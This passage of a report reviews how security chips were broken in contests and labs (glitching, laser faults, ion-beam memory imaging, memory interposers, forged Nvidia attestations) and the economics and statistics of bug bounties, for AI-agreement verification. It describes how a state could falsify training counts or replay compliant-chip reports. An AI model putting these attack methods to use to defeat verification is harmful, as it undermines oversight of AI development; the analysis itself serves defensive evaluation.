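Cullen exploited one of the chip's safeguards. When the RP2350 starts, it reads its security settings from permanent memory. To detect power faults, it also reads a known value, 0x333333, close to each sensitive read. If the known value comes back wrong, the settings are unreliable too. But when the memory lost power, it could keep returning the last value read from it. Cullen cut the power just after a check, and the chip then read 0x333333 as its settings. That value happened to switch off the main Arm cores, start a pair of RISC-V cores and allow debugging, so Cullen could read out the secret.

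Muench used a restart command that makes the chip run code from a chosen address without checking the code's signature. Normally, only approved firmware can issue this command. Muench sent an ordinary restart command over USB and disturbed the voltage so that the processor skipped one instruction, which made the chip treat the ordinary command as the restricted one. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that accepts restart commands against faults, but the function that carries them out did not check its inputs again.

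Muench and colleagues explain that the glitch detectors missed this attack because the designers had calibrated them for the chip's normal 150-megahertz clock, while the USB start-up code runs on a slower one. The attack took Muench several months, with many dead ends.

Courdesses avoided the detectors by using a laser. After grinding away part of the package to expose the back of the chip, Courdesses fired a pulse just before the signature check. The chip then checked a different piece of data, which did have a valid signature, and started the unsigned firmware. Hextree used pulses from a small coil to cause two precisely timed faults, which stopped the chip from locking part of its memory. Hextree also found that even at their highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make attacks feasible.

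The security firm IOActive read the memory directly. The chip stores each bit in an antifuse, leaving its thin insulating layer intact for a 0 and permanently breaking through it for a 1. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team removed the metal layers above the memory and scanned it with a focused ion beam, which showed the broken antifuses as bright spots.

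Because the cells share contacts in pairs, the image shows only whether at least one cell in each pair holds a 1. If the neighbouring cells are blank, the attacker can read the key directly from the image. Otherwise the attacker has to work out which cells hold the 1s. Raspberry Pi therefore describes the extraction as almost demonstrated.

IOActive's result may matter most for other chips. Synopsys, which designed the memory, advertises that reading it by physical attack is "virtually impossible", and Zonenberg and colleagues write that most of the industry believes this too. They expect similar methods to work on other antifuse memories, though they had not tested any of those when they wrote.

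### What the attacks cost

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults reliably, and the cost and complexity of laser attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* reports that commercial laser equipment costs up to $150,000 and that cheaper but effective versions cost as little as $10,000. It also describes two hackers' plan to publish a design that costs about $500. Courdesses built a laser system on a limited budget and published the manufacturing files in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025).

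A focused ion beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but attackers can rent one at a university for about $200 an hour, or about $400 to $600 with a trained operator. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on test chips, then one to two days for each target. Even two eight-hour days with an operator at $600 an hour would cost less than $10,000. An attacker might need several target chips, because the preparation can damage them.

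### The revised chip

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a corrected version, the A4. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the engineers replaced the start-up code and closed four of the five routes by changing only some of the wiring layers. They did not change the memory cells. To protect against imaging, Raspberry Pi had suggested that developers store each bit of a secret as the pair 01 or 10. Every pair contains exactly one 1, so all pairs look the same in IOActive's images.

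The company stopped making the original chip and withdrew unsold stock. This did not fix chips already in use, and by then the company had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350.

The A4 went unbroken for almost 14 months. On 18 September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team at a maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, announced that it had recovered a secret from one. The team's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes a chip set up as in the first challenge, with the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity and debugging permanently disabled.

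Privileged software could still override this "permanent" setting by writing to a particular register. The team located the register with a microscope that detects the faint light from working transistors, and set the necessary bits with laser pulses at two nearby positions. This restored debugging and gave them the secret. They estimate that their laboratory equipment cost about $250,000, far more than the earlier laser attack required. The A4's fixes may have made attacks harder, but Ledger Donjon did not test whether cheaper equipment would have been enough.

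### A second challenge without a winner

Alongside the A4, Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the software that decrypts the chip's firmware. The software uses AES, a standard cipher that is secure in itself but can leak its key through power use. To prevent this, the programmers split each sensitive value into random parts and shuffled the order of operations.

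Nobody had won after three months, so the company extended the deadline to the end of 2025. It later made the task easier by switching off the shuffling and the random variations in timing, as Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* announced, and eventually extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The company's own tests had found a leak that could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones but was too small to narrow down a real key. No winning attack appears to be public.

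A reader commented that the reward was too low for people with the necessary skills. People with those skills may also have an easier attack, because the firmware's decryption key is stored in the same permanent memory that IOActive imaged. An attacker who can read that memory doesn't need to measure the cipher.

### Laser attacks on secure elements

Secure elements are chips built mainly to protect keys, for example in bank cards and cryptocurrency wallets, so they resemble the root of trust in a verification chip more than the RP2350 does. Most detailed public evidence about them comes from laboratories, because prize contests like Raspberry Pi's are rare.

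TROPIC01, an open-source secure element from the Czech company Tropic Square, failed in much the same way as the RP2350. In June 2026, Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) disclosed that Ledger's team had used a laser to bypass the signature check on the chip's firmware during an independent audit. The flaw affected every production version.

Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that the hardware storage for secrets proved "remarkably resilient" to further attacks even after the attackers could run their own firmware. A verification chip could benefit from the same separation between firmware and secrets, although an owner who can replace the firmware might be able to falsify a training count without extracting the key.

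A month later the same team used a laser to reset the password on a wallet card made by Tangem. According to The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026), the card's secure element was certified at EAL6+, near the top of a seven-level scale, but the attack exploited Tangem's own firmware. Tangem called the risk to everyday users "virtually non-existent". In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report* (Nilov), the company stresses that an attacker would need the card, invasive preparation of the chip, laser equipment and expertise in hardware security. That defence is reasonable for ordinary users, but a state that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement would have all four.

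### How laboratories score an attack

EAL6+ is a level in the Common Criteria, an international standard under which approved laboratories evaluate security products. The evaluators attack the product and score the effort that each successful attack requires. This score, called attack potential, covers:

- the time the attack takes
- the skill of the attackers
- how much they know about the design
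- their access to the product, including the number of samples
- the equipment they use.

For smart cards and similar chips, evaluators score the work of devising an attack separately from the work of repeating it. The distinction matters for methods like IOActive's, which the company estimates takes far less time to repeat than to develop. A product fails if any attack on it scores below the threshold for the product's level.

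An unclaimed prize shows only that nobody who tried succeeded in time, whereas a certificate gives an estimate of the effort an attack would take. However, attacks that score above the highest threshold do not count against the product, even though a state may be able to carry them out. The estimate can also become outdated, for example if the price of a laser system falls from $150,000 to $500.

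Public challenges and laboratory tests can complement each other. When Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, it used a public contest to cover physical attacks and also planned an independent laboratory test for PSA Certified Level 2, a certificate for connected devices that mainly covers software attacks.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Makers of server processors claim much narrower protection against physical attack. Confidential computing encrypts a protected program's memory so that even the server's operator cannot read it. Since 2025, academic researchers have defeated this protection several times with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

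| Attack | Cost of the device | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Server's motherboard | Read and changed protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Server's memory slots | Extracted Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | About three minutes, plus control of the operating system | Forged Intel attestations and passed Nvidia's check |
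| DDRop (2026) | Low, with no exact figure | Minutes, plus control of the server | Forged Intel attestations |

KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind Battering RAM, gives the cost of that attack, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the upper limit for WireTap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* (2026) that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the access that TEE.fail needs.

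*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness in how the processor encrypts memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is identical both times. An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the memory but can recognise repeated values. WireTap's researchers also relied on recognising repeated values, and built a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings. Intel had used stronger encryption in its older chips for personal computers but, according to Chuang and colleagues, gave it up to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

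*DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), describes an attack on memory that is encrypted but not checked for freshness. An interposer makes the memory module discard new data without the processor detecting it, so the processor reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. If a server kept a running training count in such memory, its owner might be able to freeze the count at an old value.

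### How the attacks reached Nvidia's chips

None of these teams broke into an AI chip. Leading AI chips have their main memory in the same package as the processor, where this kind of interposer would not fit. But an inspector has to check more than the chip.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the check works on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. The inspector receives two signed reports, one from the server's Intel processor about the protected software and one from the Nvidia chip about itself. Together, the reports are supposed to show that the approved software is using a genuine Nvidia chip in secure mode.

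Chuang and colleagues had extracted a key that let them forge the Intel report. They obtained a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own. The check passed even though their AI workload was running without protection. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that Nvidia's system relies on the protected software on the server's main processor as its "trust anchor".

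A state could use the same trick to present reports from a compliant chip while running the real training on another. To prevent this, an AI chip would have to tie its report to the work it is doing, without relying on a server processor that the owner can tamper with.

A server's owner may not even need an interposer, because two recent attacks on AMD's server processors work entirely through software. *Mior* (2026) describes how to redirect messages inside the processor so that its memory protections are never properly set up. The attacker can then forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret from which an AMD processor derives its attestation keys. Both attacks require control of the server's low-level software, which the owner has.

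### What the manufacturers promise

In *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing* (2025), Intel described WireTap and Battering RAM as outside the scope of its memory encryption and said it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional setting on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD also considers attacks like theirs out of scope, and that Intel told them it could not fix the encryption with an update.

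The manufacturers had stated this limit in advance. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, the security model assumes that the company running the server's software may be hostile, but that whoever houses the machine will not attack the hardware. In most clouds, one company does both. Customers can often accept this because a large provider has a reputation to protect and keeps strangers away from its machines.

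*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that manufacturers should also protect against physical attacks. It points out that an attestation does not identify the company that hosts the machine, although the customer has to trust that company. Some users now check that a processor is in a secure data centre or accept only processors from an approved list. Intel likewise advises customers to find out who controls the machines they rely on.

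Research on attestation for AI has the same limit. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to use an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 to prove properties of large AI models. Its threat model includes an owner who controls the server's software and may try to forge attestations, but excludes tampering with the memory connections and physically swapping the AI chips.

### When the host is the suspect

Under an international agreement, the state that hosts the AI chips also controls the buildings, the guards and the maintenance staff. Guarded data centres protect cloud customers from interposers, but here the guards would work for the suspected attacker. An inspector could confirm that a chip is in an approved building without knowing whether anyone had tampered with it there.

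The RP2350 challenge tested a finished chip against physical attack, which remote bounties such as FETT and contests on source code do not. The entrants, mostly individuals or small teams competing for prizes of $20,000, found several ways into a chip with dedicated defences. A state could use better equipment for longer and practise on as many spare chips as it was willing to lose.

Manufacturers are starting to sell processors with more physical protection. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to a press release published by TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The proposed flexHEG enclosure would provide stronger protection, but it appears that no one has publicly tested such an enclosure around an AI chip by attacking it.

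## How many people took part, how long they worked and what they were paid

A chip may survive a public contest because it is secure or because the contestants didn't try very hard. The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of effort, because a few participants usually do most of the useful work.

### The effort behind FETT's ten vulnerabilities

More than 500 people registered for FETT's qualifying contest, but only 24 of them had earned fast-track access when DARPA opened the bounty. So most of the 580 researchers who took part in the bounty probably came from Synack's existing pool.

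DARPA's totals give some rough averages:

- 13,000 hours ÷ 580 researchers ≈ 22 hours each
- 13,000 hours ÷ 10 vulnerabilities = 1,300 hours per vulnerability
- 13,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 6.5 person-years

A company could match the total by putting 26 full-time engineers on the job for three months.

Many researchers also divided their time between processors. Harris and colleagues counted 535 who tried Morpheus II, the second most popular target. If at least as many people tried the most popular one, the average attempt on a processor lasted at most about 12 hours. That is enough time to read the documentation and try some standard attacks, but probably not to understand an unfamiliar design.

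### A few people find most of the flaws

The averages don't show how much researchers differed. The top-ranked researcher's account, published by Synack, describes six vulnerabilities (four in Sanctum and two in CHERI), while DARPA counted ten in total. The two counts may not be comparable, because one of the CHERI flaws affected three functions and DARPA could have counted it as one vulnerability or three. If they are comparable, one of the 580 researchers found 60% of the vulnerabilities, and probably no more than four others found the rest.

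This researcher joined through the qualifier. If DARPA had relied only on Synack's existing researchers, it might have missed more than half of the flaws it now knows about.

Participants' output is also uneven in other bounties. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) reports that one hacker had disclosed more than 23,000 website flaws on a single platform, while about 19% of participants had disclosed only one. The flaws were all of one common type that automated tools can search for, so a hardware contest is unlikely to have such a prolific winner.

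Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, divide the people who report flaws to Google into professionals, for whom looking for flaws is a major source of income, and incidental researchers, who mostly come across a flaw while using a product. Most participants are incidental. FETT must have had few incidental researchers, because nobody used its experimental processors in daily life. Its many unsuccessful participants presumably looked for flaws and gave up.

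A large crowd can still be useful. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 bounties on the HackerOne platform. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a programme, but the total found rose faster than the number of researchers. Maillart and colleagues see this as support for a theory that people have slightly different skills and habits, so each tests a product in ways that others would not. The question about two enclaves that broke Sanctum is an example. But the pattern may also arise because researchers prefer programmes with many flaws.

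### What FETT and Hack@DAC paid

DARPA offered cash for successful attacks in FETT, but no public source appears to give the individual amounts or the total. The only indication comes from the University of Michigan, which said "tens of thousands of dollars" was on offer. If that was the whole prize fund, it came to less than $8 per hour of work. The total may have been higher if the figure was the most one person could earn.

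The Pentagon has disclosed more about other bounties. Paganini (2022) reports in *US DoD announced the results of the Hack US bug bounty challenge* that a one-week exercise on government systems paid $75,000 for vulnerability reports and another $35,000 in bonuses.

Hack@DAC seems to reward its winners mainly with recognition. DAC promised to honour the 2025 winners at an award ceremony, and a photograph published by UC Davis shows the university's third-placed team holding certificates. Neither source mentions cash. Students may also enter for the experience. According to *Intel Harnesses Hackathons to Tackle Hardware Vulnerabilities* (Schwartz, 2024), Intel wants them to experience the work of a security researcher at a chip company.

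Counts of how many people have taken part in Hack@DAC vary widely. DAC says several hundred have since 2018, Black Hat says more than 1,000 had by 2024, and Schwartz says "thousands" have since 2017, a year before the first contest. Schwartz's figure may include Intel's other hacking events. Nobody seems to have published how many hours teams worked. A team of five that worked through an entire 48-hour final would put in 240 hours, and the two months of preparation could add far more.

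### What technology companies pay in 2026

Companies also run permanent bounties on products they have already sold. The table gives the highest rewards listed in 2026 by Apple, Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Google's figure comes from the Help Net Security article *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

| Company | Highest reward | What earns it | Attacks with physical access |
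|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $2 million | Remote control of the core of a device's operating system, with no action by the user | Up to $500,000 for sensitive data from a locked device |
| Google | $1.5 million | Lasting control of the Titan M2 security chip in a Pixel phone, with no action by the user | The route of attack affects the reward |
| Intel | $100,000 | A critical hardware flaw | Excluded |
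| AMD | $30,000 | A critical hardware flaw | Excluded if the attacker has to open the case |
| Nvidia | $15,000 | A critical flaw in certain software for its chips | Excluded |

Microsoft does not appear to have a separate reward for hardware. Its largest award in the year to June 2026 was $200,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. Microsoft (2022) reported the same maximum four years earlier, for a flaw in the software that separates virtual machines on a shared computer.

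The two largest rewards are for phone attacks that usually combine several flaws, so they don't show what a single hardware bug earns. Apple recently doubled its maximum from $1 million to $2 million, and ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google's was also $1 million until this year. Intel raised its hardware maximum from $30,000 to $100,000 in early 2018, according to SecurityWeek, and it is still $100,000. For the rest of 2018, Intel also paid up to $250,000 for side-channel flaws.

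Few researchers earn anything close to the maximum. Intel paid $935,000 in bounties in 2022, and SecurityWeek reports that 90 of that year's vulnerabilities came through the programme, so the average was about $10,400 each. Microsoft's more recent average was about $7,900 per report. Hardware flaws are also a small part of these programmes' work. Only 21 of the 374 vulnerabilities Intel fixed in 2024 were in hardware, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024*.

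### What the bounties leave out

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues found that Nvidia had no bug bounty and that other chip companies rarely paid more than $100,000. Intel and AMD still rarely pay more than that, but Nvidia's private bounties were announced that same month in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025). They cover Nvidia products and include one for "core AI elements". A separate scheme would accept reports about anything Nvidia owns but pay nothing for them.

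By November 2026 Nvidia also had an active public bounty, although in August it still stated on one of its web pages that it had none. The public bounty covers two software packages, one for writing programs that run on Nvidia's chips and one that lets isolated packages of software use the chips. It pays nothing for a flaw in the circuits or root of trust of an AI chip. The private bounties may cover more, but Nvidia has not published their scope.

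AMD pays bounties only for flaws in products on its eligible list, which includes its recent server processors and graphics cards but not its Instinct AI chips.

Intel doesn't reward reports of firmware flaws that require physical access, which its rules cover under the heading "Owner-Attacker & Physical Access Attacks". But it does generally accept attacks by a malicious operating system, which an AI chip's owner could also carry out.

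The existing bounty closest to what AI verification needs is probably Apple's for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI requests from its devices. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs unsigned code there with any privileges the attacker chooses. It pays $100,000 for using a privileged position on the network to run code that the servers' attestation does not cover. An owner trying to deceive an inspector would attempt much the same thing. However, Apple lists no reward for opening up a server.

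Researchers can also sell a flaw to an exploit broker, who may resell it to a government or a spyware company. Some brokers advertise maximum prices for phone exploits, but sales are usually private, and there appears to be no public price for an attack on an AI chip's root of trust. Apple says its $2 million reward is for attacks that could achieve similar goals to mercenary spyware, so the amount gives some idea of the prices it competes with. A chip company that offers $15,000 or $30,000 may be relying largely on researchers' goodwill.

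### Why a hard target gets shallow attention

A simple formula describes the choice facing someone who hunts bugs for money:

Expected gain = (chance of success × reward) − (hours of work × value of an hour)

Suppose a chip company offers $20,000, and a researcher could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. In the first ten hours, the researcher can try known attacks and look for obvious mistakes. Going further means learning how the chip works, which takes another 290 hours. With invented but plausible chances of success, the sums are:

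| Stage | Added chance of success | Expected reward | Cost of time | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 hours | 4% | $800 | $500 | +$300 |
| Next 290 hours | 10% | $2,000 | $14,500 | −$12,500 |

The researcher does best by stopping after ten hours. The reward would have to reach $145,000 for the researcher to break even on the next 290 hours. If hundreds of people make the same calculation, they will check the obvious attacks hundreds of times and may never study the design in depth.

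Researchers often earn less than the advertised rewards suggest, because Intel and AMD pay only the first person to report a flaw and decide the amount themselves. BGR's *AMD Refuses To Pay A $10,000 Bug Bounty For A Flaw* describes a researcher who found a way to run code on other people's computers through AMD's update software. AMD refused to pay the reward that such a flaw would normally earn.

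AMD and Nvidia also expect researchers to obtain their own test hardware. An Nvidia H100 costs about $30,000, as much as AMD's top hardware reward and twice Nvidia's top reward. Researchers can rent an AI chip to attack it through software, but no cloud company would let them physically open one.

Maillart and colleagues found that the rate of discoveries in HackerOne programmes fell in proportion to about 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since a programme's launch. By the twelfth week, the rate would be a little over a third of the first week's. Later bugs earned more on average, but the chance of finding one fell faster than the reward rose, so researchers left for newly launched programmes.

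Organisers can make taking part more profitable by lowering researchers' costs. FETT provided its emulated processors through the cloud. Intel gave computers to 20 researchers for the first event in its Project Circuit Breaker series, according to Tech Newsday's *Intel Launches Bug Bounty Expansion For Elite Hackers*. The event's scope included physical attacks, which Intel's ordinary bounty excludes.

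The formula predicts the best researchers' behaviour less well. Synack's account of the FETT attacks doesn't mention the size of the rewards. Its author had already competed in other DARPA contests, was attracted by the unusual hardware, and enjoyed seeing the designers respond to the findings. Marius Muench spent several months on the attack that won a $20,000 prize in the RP2350 challenge. Academics can publish their attacks, and security companies can use theirs to attract customers. These people may find most of the serious flaws, but an organiser cannot count on any of them to take part.

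### What happened when Google paid more

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it:

| Type of bug | Found per month: before | Found per month: after | Average reward: before | Average reward: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |
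| Flaws of high or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |

The number of exceptional reports rose by 211% while the average reward for them rose by 157%. The ratio of these changes, which economists call the elasticity of supply, was about 1.3 (211 ÷ 157). For severe flaws it was 0.24, because the number found rose by 55% while the average reward more than tripled. The estimate for exceptional reports is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 5.39.

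After the rewards rose, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but they included a small group who were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Existing participants also turned to more valuable targets. There was no significant increase in any type of bug at two other Google bounties whose rewards had not changed, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused these changes.

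These bounties covered mostly software and online services. A chip company might have to wait longer for results, since new researchers would need equipment and time to learn the hardware. The formula suggests that a higher reward would still add few people but would persuade skilled ones to keep working after the first ten hours.

Google also runs short events for invited researchers. One in June 2025 paid $1.6 million for 130 reports on Google's cloud services, according to the company's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If FETT's whole prize fund was "tens of thousands of dollars", the Google event paid at least 16 times as much.

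### Treating a reward as the cost to break a chip

The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using rewards to measure security. If researchers search harder as a reward rises, the reward at which someone first reports a flaw is an estimate of what it costs to break the product.

Maillart and colleagues describe an auction that another researcher, Ozment, based on Schechter's work. The reward starts low and rises steadily until someone claims it. Suppose the reward for breaking a chip starts at $20,000 and rises by $5,000 a month. If the first report arrives after 16 months, the estimated cost to break is:

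$20,000 + (16 × $5,000) = $100,000

If nobody has reported a flaw by then, the cost is presumably higher. An inspector could compare this cost with what a chip's owner would gain by cheating, but couldn't make that comparison with a count of participants or hours.

The estimate can be misleading because a researcher who finds a flaw in the second month may keep quiet until the reward has grown, as long as they don't expect anyone else to find it. The chip would then look more secure every month even though someone already knew how to break it. Maillart and colleagues also point out that it is hard to choose the starting reward and the rate of increase without knowing how much work the search needs or how many people will compete.

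Competition between researchers can make estimates of an attack's cost too high when they are based on rewards. Suppose an attack takes $30,000 worth of work, and a researcher thinks there is an even chance that someone else will report the flaw first. The researcher needs a reward of at least $60,000 to break even on average. A state that wants to exploit the flaw does not have to report it first, so its cost is still $30,000.

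A reward is also evidence only about the attacks that its rules allow. Intel's $100,000 bounty excludes laser attacks, so it doesn't indicate what one would cost. Even when the rules are broad, people with the right skills may be busy, work for an intelligence agency or never hear of the offer.

Nobody claimed the RP2350 challenge's $10,000 reward in the first month, and four attackers succeeded after it rose to $20,000. The attackers also had several more months, and some of them might have finished without the increase, so these results don't establish that the cost of breaking the chip is between $10,000 and $20,000.

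Any such price can also fall quickly. ThaiCERT links Google's new rules to a surge of reports, many of them poor, caused by AI tools that analyse code and help build attacks. Help Net Security quotes Google as giving priority to the kinds of flaw that are still hard to detect with AI tools. If such tools cut the 290 hours of deep study in the earlier example to 29, that time would cost $1,450 instead of $14,500. The expected reward would still be $2,000, so a search that made no financial sense at $20,000 would become worthwhile with the same chip and prize.

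## What a time-limited attack can and cannot prove

Companies have long offered prizes to anyone who can break their security products, then cited unclaimed prizes as evidence that the products are secure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998), in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, called this reasoning a fallacy. It is easy to draw the same inference from hardware contests. DARPA published FETT's results under the subheading "DARPA's first bug bounty proves SSITH processors can thwart sophisticated attacks".

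### Schneier's argument against cracking contests

Schneier objected that most contests have unfair rules. In real cryptanalysis, attackers know everything about a system except the key, and any weakness they find counts as a result. Contests often hide the design and reward only a complete break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted file and offered a prize for decrypting it. Nobody won, although cryptographers broke the cipher repeatedly.

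The better hardware contests avoid much of this problem by giving attackers source code. Hack@DAC teams receive all of it, and FETT's researchers could read the source code of Sanctum and CHERI. The problem is greatest for Morpheus II, the processor that nobody broke, because its attackers had less information.

Schneier also argued that nobody controls the analysis in a contest. If ten people each spend 100 hours, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same things, and they may not be competent. FETT partly addressed this, since Synack vetted its researchers and DARPA reported their total hours. But DARPA didn't publish how many hours they spent on each processor or what they tried.

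Small prizes were another weakness. Schneier calculated that at $125 an hour for a competent analyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, which is not enough to read the code. At the same rate, the $20,000 prize in the RP2350 challenge would have paid for four weeks, far less than the months one winner spent. Schneier accepted that good analysts work for reasons other than money, but thought they would rather study a system they could publish a paper about. Raspberry Pi let the RP2350 contestants compete for the prize and also publish their attacks.

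Even with fair rules and a large prize, a lack of successful attacks is hard to interpret. Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his home and steals a book. If nobody does, perhaps no burglar heard of the offer, or one got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing list reply, made the same point about people who break a product and wait until it is on sale.

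If Raspberry Pi had ended its RP2350 challenge after the original 30 days, it would have recorded no successful attacks, but four attackers had broken the chip by the end of 2024.

Schneier allowed some exceptions. His own company offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its Twofish cipher. The design was fully public, and the contest had no fixed definition of success. He also approved of the RSA challenges, which offered prizes for factoring large numbers, because researchers were already interested in the problem. In his view, contests can produce useful information but cannot measure security, and trust should depend on how much analysis a system has received.

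That last point is the best reply to his argument. If analysis is what counts, thousands of hours of skilled analysis that failed to break a design must be some evidence of its security, even when a contest prompted the work.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose attackers find successful attacks, or breaks, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *h* hours is:

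P(no breaks) = e^(−*rh*)

If attackers break a chip once per 1,000 hours of testing on average, the chip has a 37% chance of surviving a 1,000-hour test. Surviving one such test would therefore be weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

A common standard is to rule out any rate that would have produced at least one break 95% of the time. At the borderline rate, the chance of a clean test is 5%:

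e^(−*rh*) = 0.05, so *rh* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*h*

In other words, a clean test of 3,000 hours rules out rates above about one break per 1,000 hours.

For Morpheus II, the calculation requires an assumption about its share of FETT's hours. If it received a seventh of them, as one of seven targets, the result is:

- 13,000 hours ÷ 7 ≈ 1,860 hours
- 1,860 hours ÷ 3 = 620 hours per break

The bounty cannot rule out that the same attackers would break Morpheus II once every 620 hours, which is less than four months' work for one person.

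On the same assumption, researchers found ten vulnerabilities in about 11,140 hours on the other targets, or one per 1,114 hours. A processor as easy to break as those would have had a 19% chance of surviving 1,860 hours. But Morpheus II was the second most popular target, so it may have received more than a seventh of the hours. If it received a quarter, the chance would fall to about 4%, and its survival would be much stronger evidence that it was harder to break. DARPA could settle this by publishing the hours spent on each target.

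Strong claims about a chip's security need far more testing than FETT provided. Ten full-time attackers put in about 20,000 hours a year. To be 95% confident that such a team would have no more than a 10% chance of breaking a chip within a year, testers would need to spend about 570,000 hours attacking it without success, which is 44 times the total hours spent in FETT.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

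Engineers face the same problem with computers that must almost never fail, such as those that help to fly aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should conclude after seeing it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. They used Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. Starting from a belief that represents complete ignorance, they obtained:

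P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has even odds of running for another 1,000. For Morpheus II, with the same assumed share of FETT's hours, the formula gives even odds of surviving another 1,860 hours of similar attacks and a 9% chance of surviving ten times as many.

Regulators ask that some aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By this formula, showing even a median life of a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that an observer can become highly confident sooner only by starting with strong beliefs, which need their own evidence.

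### Why an hour of attack is not a standard unit

Both calculations treat every hour of attack as equivalent. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) examined how far reliability statistics apply to deliberate attacks and proposed measuring effort instead of time. Effort includes money, skill and what an attacker learns by practising on a different machine, so a bribe can count as a lot of effort even though it takes almost no time.

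Attackers also learn from failure, so their chance of success can rise the longer a system goes unbroken, which a constant rate does not allow for. In one flawed password check at Hack@DAC, only 256 passwords were possible. An attacker who tries them in turn has a 1 in 256 chance with the first guess. After 246 failures, ten passwords remain, so the next guess has a 1 in 10 chance.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that attackers abandon methods that don't work, learn from each other and invent attacks that neither they nor the owner could have imagined at the start. The owner may also miss some breaks, so even a count of zero breaks can be wrong.

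There is some evidence that a constant rate can still be a reasonable approximation. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from experiments in which people tried to break into computer systems. They proposed that attackers go through three phases:

- Learning: they get to know the system and have little success.
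- Standard attacks: they try known methods and succeed much more often.
- Innovative attacks: they have to invent new methods, and success becomes rare again.

During the standard phase, the times between breaks were consistent with a constant rate. FETT's researchers averaged only about 22 hours each on unfamiliar processors, so they probably spent many of those hours learning how the processors worked. Fewer people working the same total hours over a longer contest might have found more vulnerabilities.

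Repeated work also makes a clean record weaker evidence of security. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that treating tests as independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". If half the hours on Morpheus II were spent on attacks that someone else had already tried, only about 930 would count. The bounty could then not rule out a rate of one break every 310 hours.

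### Estimating hidden flaws from planted ones

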